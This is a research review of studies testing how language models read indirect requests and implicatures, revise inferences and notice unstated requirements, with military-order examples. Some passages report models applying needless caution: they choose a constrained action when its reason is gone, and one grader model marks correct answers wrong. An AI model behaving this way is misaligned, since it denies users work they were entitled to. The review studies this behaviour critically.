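*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) reversed this design by keeping a question fixed and changing the situation. In one item, a timid house guest says "Don't you feel cold?" to a host sitting beside an open, drafty window. The reader chooses among five interpretations: the guest wants the host to close the window, wants the host to put on a jacket, is offering to turn on the heater, is complaining of cruelty, or is simply asking. Most of the wrong answers would be right for the same question in another situation, so the reader cannot choose correctly from the wording alone.

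On 400 hard items, the twelve models scored between 0.45 (GPT-5 Nano) and 0.67 (OpenAI's o3), while people averaged 0.88. Guessing would give 0.20. The way Arai and Ren chose the items explains part of the gap between models and people.

The study kept the 819 items on which at least four of five people agreed. This selection partly explains the high human score, because it guarantees that the average person agrees with the majority at least 80% of the time. The 400 hard items came from cases where models tended to disagree with people, or where people had rejected the answer that GPT-4o intended when it wrote the situation. On these items, people's answer matched GPT-4o's intended one only 27% of the time. The hard set therefore consists largely of situations that failed to convey their intended meaning or that models were already known to misread. On the full set, which includes the easier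 items, GPT-4o scored 82%.

In the paper's introduction, GPT-4o scores highest on the hard items, at 76%, but in the results table it scores 62%, behind o3. The table is the safer source because it averages three runs per model and matches the surrounding discussion, which describes most models as clustering near 60%. If the 76% figure were correct, the gap between GPT-4o and human readers would be less than half as wide as it is at 62%.

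These errors are the opposite of the overly literal readings in the price experiment. In one item, a younger sibling is struggling with the groceries, and an older one "confidently" asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People interpreted this as an offer of help, but a model interpreted it as "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another item, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for the volume to be turned down. People interpreted this as a request, but a model interpreted it as an apology. In both cases, the model gave too much weight to one detail of the scene. An officer's assistant might similarly read "CAN YOU REACH BRIDGE BY 0600" as a reprimand for being slow and miss the order to move.

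DRInQ mixes requests with insults, promises, thanks and other acts, so its overall scores don't measure how well models recognize requests in particular. The newest models in its table, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

### A model that preferred the indirect reading

In an older study, *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured literal and indirect readings separately. They wrote 120 pairs of short scenes in Korean, with both scenes in a pair ending in the same statement. For example, "It's nice outside" answers a question about the weather in one scene, and in the other a wife says it to a husband who has spent the weekend on the sofa. Twelve models from around 2024 and 52 people chose what the speaker was doing from four options, which always included both the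 literal and the indirect reading.

Eleven of the models did worse on the indirect scenes than on the direct ones, by about 32 percentage points on average. Claude 3 Opus was the exception, scoring 69% on direct scenes and 75% on indirect ones. People also did better on indirect scenes, scoring 75% on direct scenes and 80% on indirect ones.

Claude 3 Opus shows that a language model need not lean towards the literal reading, but it was only about as good as GPT-4 at telling direct scenes from indirect ones. GPT-4 scored 85% on direct scenes and 58% on indirect ones, an average of 71%, and Claude 3 Opus averaged 72%. The models differed mainly in how they read unclear scenes, where GPT-4 leaned towards the literal reading and Claude 3 Opus towards the indirect one. A test with only one kind of scene would therefore have put the model that leaned that way far ahead.

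Among the indirect scenes, people and nearly all the models did worst on statements meant to get someone to act. People got 72% of these right and Claude 3 Opus 63%. Ten of the other models scored below 39%. (GPT-4's printed figures for each type duplicate those of Mistral-small and don't fit its own total, so they are probably a mistake.) Statements of plain fact were harder to recognize as requests than complaints or opinions. When a speaker pointed at the air conditioner and said "It's too cold", 51 of the 52 people and ten of the twelve models recognized a request. When a staff member told customers queuing outside a restaurant "It's sold out", all the people and models took it as information, although the answer key said he was suggesting they go elsewhere.

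If every reader rejects the official answer, the answer key is more likely to be wrong than the readers are. The customers will leave whether or not the speaker is suggesting it, because the fact itself gives them a reason to go. Military reports often work the same way. A patrol that sends "DECK CRACKED" may only be reporting the crack, but the engineers should still bring repair equipment. A test of whether the patrol was reporting or requesting would not measure whether the engineers knew what to do.

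### Telling a model to look for implied meaning

The simplest remedy is to warn the model that people don't always say what they want. Arai and Ren tried this with several added instructions. One was to read the speaker charitably, another was not to draw conclusions from irrelevant details, and a third was to consider the question, the situation and the speaker's intention in turn. On the full set, the best of these raised GPT-5 Nano from 41% to 73% and GPT-5 Mini from 71% to 81%, but larger models gained little or nothing. GPT-5 Nano's 41% is odd because it scored 45% on the hard items alone. The two tests may have used different set-ups, in which case the added instructions may have helped partly by explaining the task.

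In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 messages of the kind people send to a chatbot and sorted them by whether the sender mainly wants information, guidance or a response to his feelings. By their rules, "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" is a request for guidance. When they asked models to sort the messages, GPT-4o matched the most common human answer on 26 of the 30. GPT-3.5 matched it on 10, about what guessing among three categories would give.

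Hota and Jokinen then had models answer the messages, with or without a short description of the category in the prompt. The 84 people who rated the answers found those written with the description more relevant and better overall. For messages requesting guidance, the description raised ratings by about 0.25 points for relevance and 0.40 for quality on a five-point scale. In a follow-up, people compared ten pairs of answers and chose the one written with the description 67.6% of the time. Hota and Jokinen had drawn those pairs from cases where individual ratings already differed by more than two points, so the percentage doesn't estimate how often people would prefer such answers in general.

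In this experiment the researchers worked out what the sender wanted and told the model. The gain shows that models answer better when given the sender's intention, which is useful where the channel reveals it. If every message on a net is an order, the prompt can include that fact, but if the net mixes orders with reports and questions, someone still has to sort them. A general instruction to treat statements as possible orders might help, but judging by the two models in the Korean study, it could just replace missed orders with false alarms. Chen and colleagues didn't test any remedy, so it isn't known whether a warning would get their assistants to perform the actions they left out.

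### How indirect requests appear in command

None of these experiments used military orders or military readers, but some of their items resemble the ways in which commanders ask for things.

A senior officer who says "I'd like eyes on that ridge" is expressing a wish, and his staff will send someone to watch the ridge. *Lost in the Request* includes requests phrased as wishes, so the losses it reports are relevant here. However, its rewritten requests kept every detail of the task, while the officer doesn't say who should go, how, or for how long. His rank also makes the wish an order. Some situations in DRInQ mention who has authority over whom, but none of the experiments changes only the speaker's rank to test whether the interpretation changes.

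A question about ability, such as "CAN YOU REACH BRIDGE BY 0600", is a conventional way to make a request and is common in models' training data. The hard part is telling whether it is an order or a planner's genuine question. The closest test of this is DRInQ, which keeps the question fixed and changes the situation. The Korean pairs are the closest test of the same distinction for bare reports such as "DECK CRACKED". Most of the models tested did worst on this form, although those models are now old.

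"BDE CROSSES 0630" has no close counterpart, because the reader has to infer the unmentioned task of clearing the road from a timetable. If a researcher submitted it as an indirect version of "Clear the road by 0630", the gates in *Lost in the Request* would probably reject it, because it is no longer a request for the same thing.

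## Whether models recover and revise implied meaning

Suppose the officer has read "SEIZE BRIDGE NLT 0600. BDE CROSSES 0630" and concluded that the bridge must still carry vehicles at 0630. At 0500 he gets another message, "BDE CROSSING CANX" (CANX means "cancelled"). It doesn't mention the bridge, but it removes the main reason for keeping the deck intact. He still has to seize the bridge, because nobody has withdrawn that part of the order.

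The officer has to draw an inference from one message and revise it after the next. Researchers have tested for years whether language models draw such inferences, but the first test set on whether models drop them dates from 2026.

### An early yes-or-no test

When Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies "I have to work", he implies that he can't. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested models on 600 exchanges from a public dataset in which the reply similarly implies yes or no. They wrote each exchange twice, ending once with "which means no" and once with "which means yes", and counted a model as correct if it gave the right version the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

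Base models, which are trained only to predict general text, did little better than guessing. GPT-3 scored 57.7%. BlenderBot, which had further training on conversations, scored 53.4%, so training on dialogue wasn't enough. The best results came from models also trained to follow a wide variety of instructions, such as OpenAI's text-davinci-001 at 72.3% and GPT-4 at 81.8%.

Ruis and colleagues credited the instruction training, but OpenAI hadn't published how it trained its models. The researchers' cleanest comparison used two versions of a model from the company Cohere that differed only in this training. With no solved examples in the prompt, the instruction-trained version scored 60.2% and the other 58.5%. With five examples, they scored 75.4% and 65.1%. The examples helped even when their answers were random, so they probably showed the model what form of answer to give, not how to interpret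 a reply.

When the prompt also included worked reasoning, GPT-4 reached 86.5%, matching the average person. The test therefore stopped distinguishing the best models from people several model generations ago. GPT-4 still did worse when the answer depended on the situation ("Want to stay for a nightcap?" "I've gotta get up early") than when a single word such as "some" indicated it. The meaning of the bridge order also depends on the situation.

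A yes-or-no answer also leaves out much of what a reply can convey. Ruis and colleagues give the example of someone who asks to borrow a stapler and hears "Here's the key to my office." The answer is yes, but the reply also implies that the stapler is in the office and the office is locked. "BDE CROSSES 0630" likewise conveys several things at once.

### What each stage of training adds

Base models have improved a great deal since then. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the yes-or-no test on newer base models, again without solved examples. OLMo-2 32B scored 75.5%, more than text-davinci-001 scored with instruction training. Qwen3 0.6B, about 300 times smaller than GPT-3, scored 63.8%. The exchanges have been public for years, so the newer models' training data may include some of them, but the ability now seems unlikely to depend on instruction training.

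Yu and colleagues also built their own test, in which each question has two possible replies. Someone asked "Are you going to the gym?" might say "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker means by one reply and why he might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 marked the explanations out of ten against reference answers that GPT-4o wrote and people checked.

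Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored about 6. Scores generally rose after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample instructions and answers. They rose again, usually to 8 or more, after preference optimization, in which the model learns which of two answers people prefer. The one reversal in head-to-head comparisons was OLMo-2 32B, whose base version beat its fine-tuned version 57% to 43%.

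Some of this gain may come from writing better explanations rather than understanding speakers better. Preference optimization trains a model to write answers that readers like, and GPT-4.1 may give higher scores for the same qualities. Human raters agreed with its scores fairly well, but they were judging the same explanations. The yes-or-no test requires no explanation, so it is better evidence that pre-training supplies much of the ability.

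### Which mistakes models make

A model that misses an implied meaning may have taken the words literally or invented something. An overall score doesn't distinguish these errors, but the answer options in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) do. In one item, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going out?" The options include the intended request to take out the garbage, a literal question about his plans, and distractors such as his wife wanting him to bring friends over.

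The study collected answers from 374 people on seven phenomena, including irony, metaphor and white lies, with 20 to 40 items for each. When people were wrong, they usually chose the literal option, and so did the best models of the time, text-davinci-002 and Flan-T5 XL. These models did worst on humour, irony and replies that flout Grice's maxims, all of which depend on someone breaking an expectation.

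Removing the story and showing only the remark hurt models and people most on irony, and much less on indirect requests and metaphors. Apparently, they can recognize many indirect requests from the wording alone. The models also scored reasonably well on most tasks when the researchers shuffled the words of the story, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model followed what happened. Hu and colleagues warn against expecting the same behaviour in applications.

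All these models are now obsolete, and literal answers are no longer the only typical error. In the harder situations that Arai and Ren tested in 2026, models often read too much into a remark. The researchers attribute this to misjudging which implied meanings the evidence supports.

Llama 2 70B was already making such errors in *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 14 tasks with about 28,000 items. When a speaker who was asked about dinner plans answered "I have reservations at the new French place", the model read this as "Yes, but with some conditions." Models' accuracy also fell by 20% or more on average when a hint explained why the wrong reading of a figurative sentence was wrong, instead of why the right one was right. People's accuracy changed by about 1%.

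Sravanthi and colleagues also checked whether Llama 2 70B and people erred on the same items. On one task they were equally accurate, and people's answers correlated with the official ones at 0.75. If the model's mistakes were unrelated to people's, its answers would correlate with theirs at about 0.56 (0.75 × 0.75). The measured correlation was 0.55, which suggests the mistakes were largely unrelated. If this still holds for newer models, a staff officer who checks a model's reading only where he would hesitate himself will miss many of its errors.

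### Testing whether a model withdraws an inference

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, introduced ImplicatureX, a set of 271 implicatures with a later remark that weakens or withdraws each one. There are four kinds of item:

- 46 sentences with "some" from recorded telephone calls. "Some places nail them for tax" implies that not all do, until the speaker adds "I think they all do that now."
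- 31 passages from the *Wall Street Journal*, where one sentence implies a cause or consequence of another.
- 144 constructed dialogues. Someone asks "Do you need help with anything?" and hears "I think C was looking for someone to do X", then "Though they must be done by now."
- 50 stretches of natural telephone conversation. "We're close to the golf course" implies that the speakers play near home, and "Unfortunately the house is taking up time" undercuts this.

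A linguist checked every item, and a second linguist checked a batch of them. On that batch, the two agreed about 85% of the time on whether an implicature was plausible.

The researchers show a model the conversation and one interpretation, then ask whether the interpretation is true or false. Call the original remark u, the belief it implies b, and the later remark x. P is the probability the model gives to "true" or "false". There are three measures:

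- Recognition: the model thinks b more likely true than false after the original remark. P(b | u) > P(not b | u).
- Cancellation: the later remark lowers the probability of b. P(b | u, x) < P(b | u).
- Joint belief update: the model does both on the same item.

In the bridge example, u would be the order, b would be "the bridge must carry vehicles at 0630", and x would be "BDE CROSSING CANX". A model that went from 0.95 to 0.40 would pass all three measures. A model that went from 0.95 to 0.94 would also pass, even though it would go on protecting the bridge as before, because the measures depend only on the direction of the change, not its size.

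For comparison, about five people rated each interpretation from 1 ("absolutely impossible") to 7 ("absolutely certain"), with and without the later remark. The researchers adjusted for how each person used the scale and averaged the ratings, which makes the human scores steadier than one person's judgement. People were given practice items and had to try again if their rating went the wrong way. The models got no practice, so some of the human advantage may come from the set-up.

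### Recognition without the remark

Models did well on "some" and on the newspaper passages, less well on constructed dialogue, and poorly on natural conversation. But as a control, the researchers also removed the conversation and asked models whether they believed the interpretation anyway. The table shows recognition scores for two models. "Thinking" means the model reasons in writing before it answers.

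| Items | People | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking, no conversation | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B, no conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Newspaper passages | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Constructed dialogue | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Natural conversation | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Llama 3.3 70B has the best score of the large models on natural conversation, 0.60, but it scores higher, 0.64, without seeing the conversation. GPT-5.4 Thinking scores only 0.44, but that is more than twice its score without the conversation, so it is probably better than Llama at interpreting conversation.

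The test allows this because the correct answer on recognition is always "true", so a model that answers "true" to everything gets full marks. In the control, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, accepted 92% of the natural interpretations and all the constructed ones with no conversation to support them. Adding near-identical items whose correct answer is "false", as minimal-pair tests do, would remove the advantage of always answering "true".

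The same bias complicates any claim about the best model. The 0.60 and the other headline figures cover only the largest and newest model in each family. Qwen 3 4B recognized 0.78 of the natural implicatures, the same as people, but it still recognized 0.58 when the conversation was left out. It may have understood some of them correctly, but it tended to agree even without the conversation.

The researchers didn't ask people to judge the interpretations without the conversation, so it is unclear how much of the human score also comes from plausibility. An officer, too, has expectations about bridges before any order arrives. Those expectations help when the situation is typical, but they lead to the wrong interpretation when headquarters wants something unusual.

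#### "Some" and "all"

The control matters most for the "some" items, where the best large model, Gemma 3 27B, matched people's perfect score. An interpretation such as "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax" is plausible on its own, and several models accepted every such interpretation without seeing the original sentence. Their high scores are therefore weak evidence that they can infer "not all" from "some".

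"Some" is also an unusually easy case. How readily people infer that a stronger word doesn't apply depends on the pair of words, and *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that tests built only on "some" and "all" may overestimate models' ability. In a report from the bridge, "SOME LANES CLEAR" strongly suggests that others are blocked, but "DECK DAMAGED" suggests less strongly that the deck is not destroyed, because the sender may not have inspected it closely.

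Reasoning before answering often made models worse at recognizing that "some" implies "not all". GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.80 to 0.67 and Qwen 3 14B's from 0.89 to 0.59, although Qwen 3 4B's stayed at 1.00. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) likewise reports that thinking makes reasoning models read "some" and "or" literally. In logic, "some" is compatible with "all", and a model that works through the question carefully may settle on that reading.

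Models can draw the same inference as people but draw it too strongly. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared ratings of a person's ability after sentences with "even" and "only". People's ratings averaged 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only", while a language model's averaged 1.41 and 5.00. The party-game guesses described earlier showed similar overconfidence.

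ImplicatureX does not cover manner implicatures, which depend on how a speaker phrases something. The main evidence on them is still the set of roundabout remarks discussed earlier.

### Revising a belief

Qwen 3 32B Thinking did best of the large models on the joint update, scoring 0.76 on constructed dialogue and 0.40 on natural conversation. People scored 0.90 and 0.72. There were only 50 natural items, so each one changes a score by 0.02. The 95% intervals for natural conversation are about 0.28 to 0.54 for the model and 0.58 to 0.83 for people, so chance is unlikely to explain that gap. On recognition, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.60 and people scored 0.78, but that gap is only nine items and much less certain.

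A low joint score can mean that a model failed to revise its belief or that it never held the belief in the first place. Multiplying the published proportions by 50 gives the number of items behind each score and separates the two:

| Natural conversation, 50 items | Recognized the implicature | Lowered the probability after cancellation | Did both | Share of recognized implicatures it then lowered |
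|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 46 | 36 | 92% |
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking | 21 | 42 | 20 | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 22 | 18 | 17 | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 30 | 18 | 60% |

Qwen 3 32B Thinking revised 95% of the beliefs it had formed, though this figure may overstate how well it revises, since tiny falls in belief count as much as large ones. Its problem in natural conversation was recognizing implicatures, and it missed 29 of the 50. If it read orders the same way, "BDE CROSSING CANX" would be the easier message for it to handle, and the danger would be that it had never understood why the bridge mattered.

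The figures for Llama 3.3 70B fit what the control suggested. If the model accepted the interpretations because they sounded plausible, and not because of what the speaker said, it would be less likely to drop them when the speaker took the remark back.

People also found some implicatures harder to give up than others. For natural conversation, the more likely they thought an interpretation was at first, the more likely they thought it was after the cancellation, with a correlation of 0.63. This is often reasonable. For example, an officer who has seen engineers marking lanes for heavy traffic on the far bank should keep some belief that the bridge matters, even after the brigade's crossing is called off.

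#### Are models better at keeping beliefs than changing them?

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models maintain beliefs better than they change them. To test this, they replaced the cancelling remark with an irrelevant one or with one that strengthened the implicature. "RATIONS 0800" would be irrelevant to the bridge, while "TANKS CROSS FIRST" would strengthen the need for a sound deck. On natural conversation, they report that GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for keeping its belief after an irrelevant remark and 0.32 each for strengthening and cancelling. (Their full results give 0.36 for cancelling.)

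The scores for keeping and changing a belief use different standards. A model counts as keeping a belief if its probability stays on the same side of 0.5, so a move from 0.95 to 0.55 passes, but it counts as changing one only if the probability moves in the right direction. Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, favoured "false" on every item, so it scored 0.00 for recognition and 1.00 for keeping its beliefs.

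The way the researchers estimated probabilities also puts GPT-5.4 at a disadvantage. They could read the open models' probabilities directly, but for OpenAI's models they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. If all ten answers are "true" or all ten are "false", the estimate is already 1.0 or 0, and a later remark can't move it any further in that direction.

Small changes are easy to miss even when the probability has room to rise. If a model's probability rose from 0.95 to 0.99 on every item, ten samples before and ten after would show a rise on only about 37% of items, which is close to GPT-5.4's score of 0.32 for strengthening.

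Several results suggest that this is a large part of the explanation. On natural conversation, all four set-ups of OpenAI's models scored lower than all 24 open models, both for strengthening and for cancelling. Qwen 3 0.6B scored 0.52 for cancelling and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.36, though the smaller model is unlikely to understand cancellation better. In the table above, GPT-5.4 Thinking's estimates fell for 17 of the 22 implicatures it recognized, but for only one of the 28 it didn't, where most of its estimates may already have been zero.

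The researchers also tried blunter cancellations, such as "I'm not saying that you could help by doing X for C." The military equivalent would be "BRIDGE NEED NOT BE INTACT". GPT-5.4 Thinking's score on natural conversation rose only from 0.36 to 0.50. The researchers suggest that models may have trouble with negation, but 0.50 is roughly the highest possible score if about half the estimates started at zero.

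Sampling can't fully explain the trouble with strengthening, because some open models had it too. Llama 3.3 70B showed no rise on any of the 31 newspaper passages. Its probabilities may have been so close to 1 that the computer recorded no increase, or adding any sentence may have made the model less confident. In the second case, a model would also get credit for cancellations it hadn't understood. The scores for irrelevant remarks would miss such small falls in confidence, because they count only beliefs that cross 0.5.

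GPT-5.4's 0.96 and 0.32 are therefore weak evidence that it revises its beliefs too little. A fairer comparison would have models give the same seven-point rating that people gave, and measure how much each remark changed it. For orders, it would also need to test whether models revise too much. After "BDE CROSSING CANX", a model that took the whole operation to be cancelled would pass the cancellation measure, because it would no longer believe that the bridge must carry vehicles at 0630, but the unit would stay where it was.

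## Whether models act on an unstated purpose

A reader can understand everything the sender implied and still defeat the sender's purpose, because that purpose may have requirements that nobody thought to mention. In February 2026, for example, a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models and found only five that answered correctly in repeated trials.

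The question contains no difficult words, so vocabulary can't explain the error. Kévin states his goal and leaves out only what it requires, which is that the car be at the car wash. Models seem to know this. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version of the question 20 times, and it never recommended driving. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself 19 times. The follow-up is a leading question, but the model could hardly have corrected itself without knowing that the car has to be there.

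The bridge order is a harder case of the same kind because it only hints at its purpose. Like the 50 metres, the deadline is a prominent detail, and it favours the quickest methods, including artillery.

### Distance against purpose

Li and colleagues measured how the distance and the purpose combine in a model's answer. They took seven open models and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked the same models about going out for coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. Each answer received a score:

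s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking, and each extra point multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7. If the purpose determined the choice, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance.

In six of the seven models, the purpose lowered the score at every distance, but the score still started well above zero and fell as the distance grew, much as the coffee score did. These models switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

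The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, apparently because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. At 10 metres, it scored +0.9 for coffee and −2.1 for the car wash, a drop of 3.0. Qwen3.5-27B had a slightly larger drop of 3.7, but it fell from +6.1 to +2.4 and so still favoured walking.

Li and colleagues describe the drop as roughly constant across distances, but for Qwen3-8B it was 8.8 points at 10 metres and averaged 4.9 over the whole range. The high correlations they report between the two curves (0.80 to 0.97 for the car wash) are also weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate. The better evidence is that the six models gave the wrong answer at short distances and the right one at long distances, although the car has to be at the car wash in both cases.

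The method also made the models answer immediately, with no written reasoning. That matters for GPT-OSS-120B, which preferred driving on all six phrasings of the car-wash question with this method but did badly on similar questions when it could write a full answer.

### Which requirements models miss

Those written answers come from the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB, a set of 500 everyday prompts that Li and colleagues gave to 14 models. In 142 of them an obvious consideration, such as a short distance or a low price, points to one action and an unstated requirement rules it out. The models chose correctly 84.2% of the time on average, but the result depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

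| Kind of requirement | Example of the problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed at that hour | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | One person can't carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre and can't be driven | 93.3% |

GPT-OSS-120B scored only 31.7% on presence. The requirement that the bridge carry a brigade looks most like capability, which models handled well. But the resemblance is loose, because the sofa is too heavy before anyone acts, while the officer has to foresee that his own artillery would make the bridge useless.

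Average accuracy also rose as the misleading detail became weaker, from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% across three versions of the same nineteen scenarios. If the same holds for orders, a model should be more likely to overlook the deck when the deadline is tight.

HOB also has rewritten prompts in which the requirement no longer applies, for example because the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. Accuracy on these was lower, at 73.9%, which suggests that models sometimes give the cautious answer even when nothing in the prompt calls for it. The comparison is rough because the rewrites differ from the originals by about ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 pairs that the researchers checked met their later standard for a minimal pair.

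### Selectivity

A model that always recommends driving gets the car-wash question right without considering the car, just as one that always answers "true" gets full marks for recognition in ImplicatureX. To detect such habits, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each in two nearly identical versions. In one pair, the user has to move either a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp, and the right choice depends on which it is.

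For each model they estimated two probabilities from seven answers per version. pA is how often it chooses the constrained action, such as driving, when the requirement applies, and pR is how often it chooses that action when the requirement has gone. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

GPT-5.4 chose the constrained action in 92% of its answers when the requirement applied and in 31% when it didn't, so its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. A model that always drives or always walks scores 0, because its two rates are equal.

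A model can lose selectivity in two ways. Under-activation (1 − pA) means missing a requirement that applies, as when an officer shells a bridge that his brigade needs. Over-activation (pR) means applying a requirement that doesn't hold, as when an officer holds back artillery to protect the bridge even though the brigade is crossing at a ford.

| | pA | pR | Selectivity | pA on presence items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
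| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than people, but the difference could be chance, because its 95% interval (0.82 to 0.92) includes the human figure. Claude Opus 4.6's interval (0.74 to 0.89) also includes it. GPT-5.4 scored clearly below people.

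As in DRInQ, the human score is probably too high, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the scenarios and to score people. New raters would probably score somewhat below 0.867, which would put several more models at about the human level.

#### Why ordinary accuracy misses over-activation

Most tests of hidden requirements include only cases where the requirement applies, so they measure only pA. Claude Opus 4.6 gets a perfect score on such a test. In the paired version, however, it usually still chose the constrained action in 19 of the 100 scenarios when the reason for it was gone. This over-activation ranged from 12% to 39% across the ten models, compared with 10% for the raters.

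By definition, ordinary accuracy overstates a model's average accuracy across both versions by (over-activation − under-activation) / 2. For GPT-5.4 this is (0.306 − 0.084) / 2, or 0.111, so its accuracy drops from 92% to about 80% when both versions are counted. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models by ordinary accuracy and fourth by the paired score.

Over-activation often does less damage than under-activation. Someone who hires a van to move a lamp wastes money, but the lamp arrives. Over-activation is more serious when caution itself can cause harm. For example, a unit that forgoes artillery to protect a deck nobody needs may lose soldiers in the assault.

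Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models haven't solved the car-wash problem is true of GPT-5.4, which chose correctly in only 47% of its answers on presence items. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on those items, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made few. The original question had been public for five months when the models were tested in July 2026, so training on it may have helped. Still, the better models' typical error had become excess caution, similar to the way models in DRInQ read too much into a remark.

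Graders can make the same mistake. In a further check, GPT-5.4 was given a description of the hidden requirement when marking answers to CORE-100. Where the requirement no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without the description, it marked all 480 answers in the check correctly. Anyone who uses a model to score responses to orders should write separate marking instructions for each version of an order.

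### Noticing a problem and going ahead anyway

A model can also state a requirement and then give an answer that violates it. About a tenth of the wrong answers in Jo's experiment stated that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) looked for this systematically with 1,145 requests that cannot succeed, such as a plan to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that could lead the model to start calculating.

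The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go ahead on 54.8% of the requests. GLM-5.1 did so on 27.1%, and on another 44.0% it recognized the problem and complied anyway. These figures don't estimate rates in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept only requests that had already made a strong model fail, and they counted noticing the problem and then complying as a failure. But they show that a model can recognize a problem without acting on it. For example, a staff assistant might note that the deck is cracked and then produce a crossing timetable that assumes it is sound.

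### From advice to action

The models discussed so far only gave advice. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, so it can also look for requirements that the user didn't mention. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models as agents on a simulated iPhone in 205 scenarios. In one, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can share a podcast, one earbud each. The agent should also correct a balance setting that favours one ear and switch the sound to mono, because otherwise each person hears only one channel.

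The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of scenarios. It met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average, so many of its failures were partial. In 156 partly successful attempts by various models, the researchers found agents that acted without checking the calendar or current settings, turned on a feature but not the settings it depended on, or changed something permanently that should have been temporary.

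The 48.3% pass rate depends heavily on how the researchers chose the scenarios. Whenever a strong model succeeded at a draft scenario, their procedure made it harder and tried again. They then kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed completely. A pass rate near one half is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence of how often an assistant would fail an ordinary user.

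The phone was also a simulation run by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose it because it gave the same result 98.6% of the time when they repeated the same actions. That makes the test repeatable, but the simulated phone may still behave unlike a real one. In the AirPods scenario, the scenario's rules pause the podcast when the agent switches to mono, and an agent that doesn't restart it fails. Such a failure may come more from overlooking a side effect than from misunderstanding what the user wanted.

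Both researchers work for Labelbox, which sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers and so benefits if models turn out to need more of either. They print a complete scenario with its scoring rules, so readers can judge whether its demands are reasonable. A more basic limitation is that every scenario has a hidden requirement, and none is paired with a matching version that lacks one. An agent that always checked for backups and adjusted accessibility settings would gain marks whether or not it understood why those steps mattered. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions, while an officer on a radio net can often ask for clarification.

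#### When the user doesn't know the requirement

In the AirPods scenario, the user would probably recognize the missing requirement once someone mentioned it. A commander may not have thought of the requirement at all, such as the weight limit of a damaged span. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 64 software and research tasks around this second situation in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*. In their main example, payments keep timing out and the user asks for a module that retries them. The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice.

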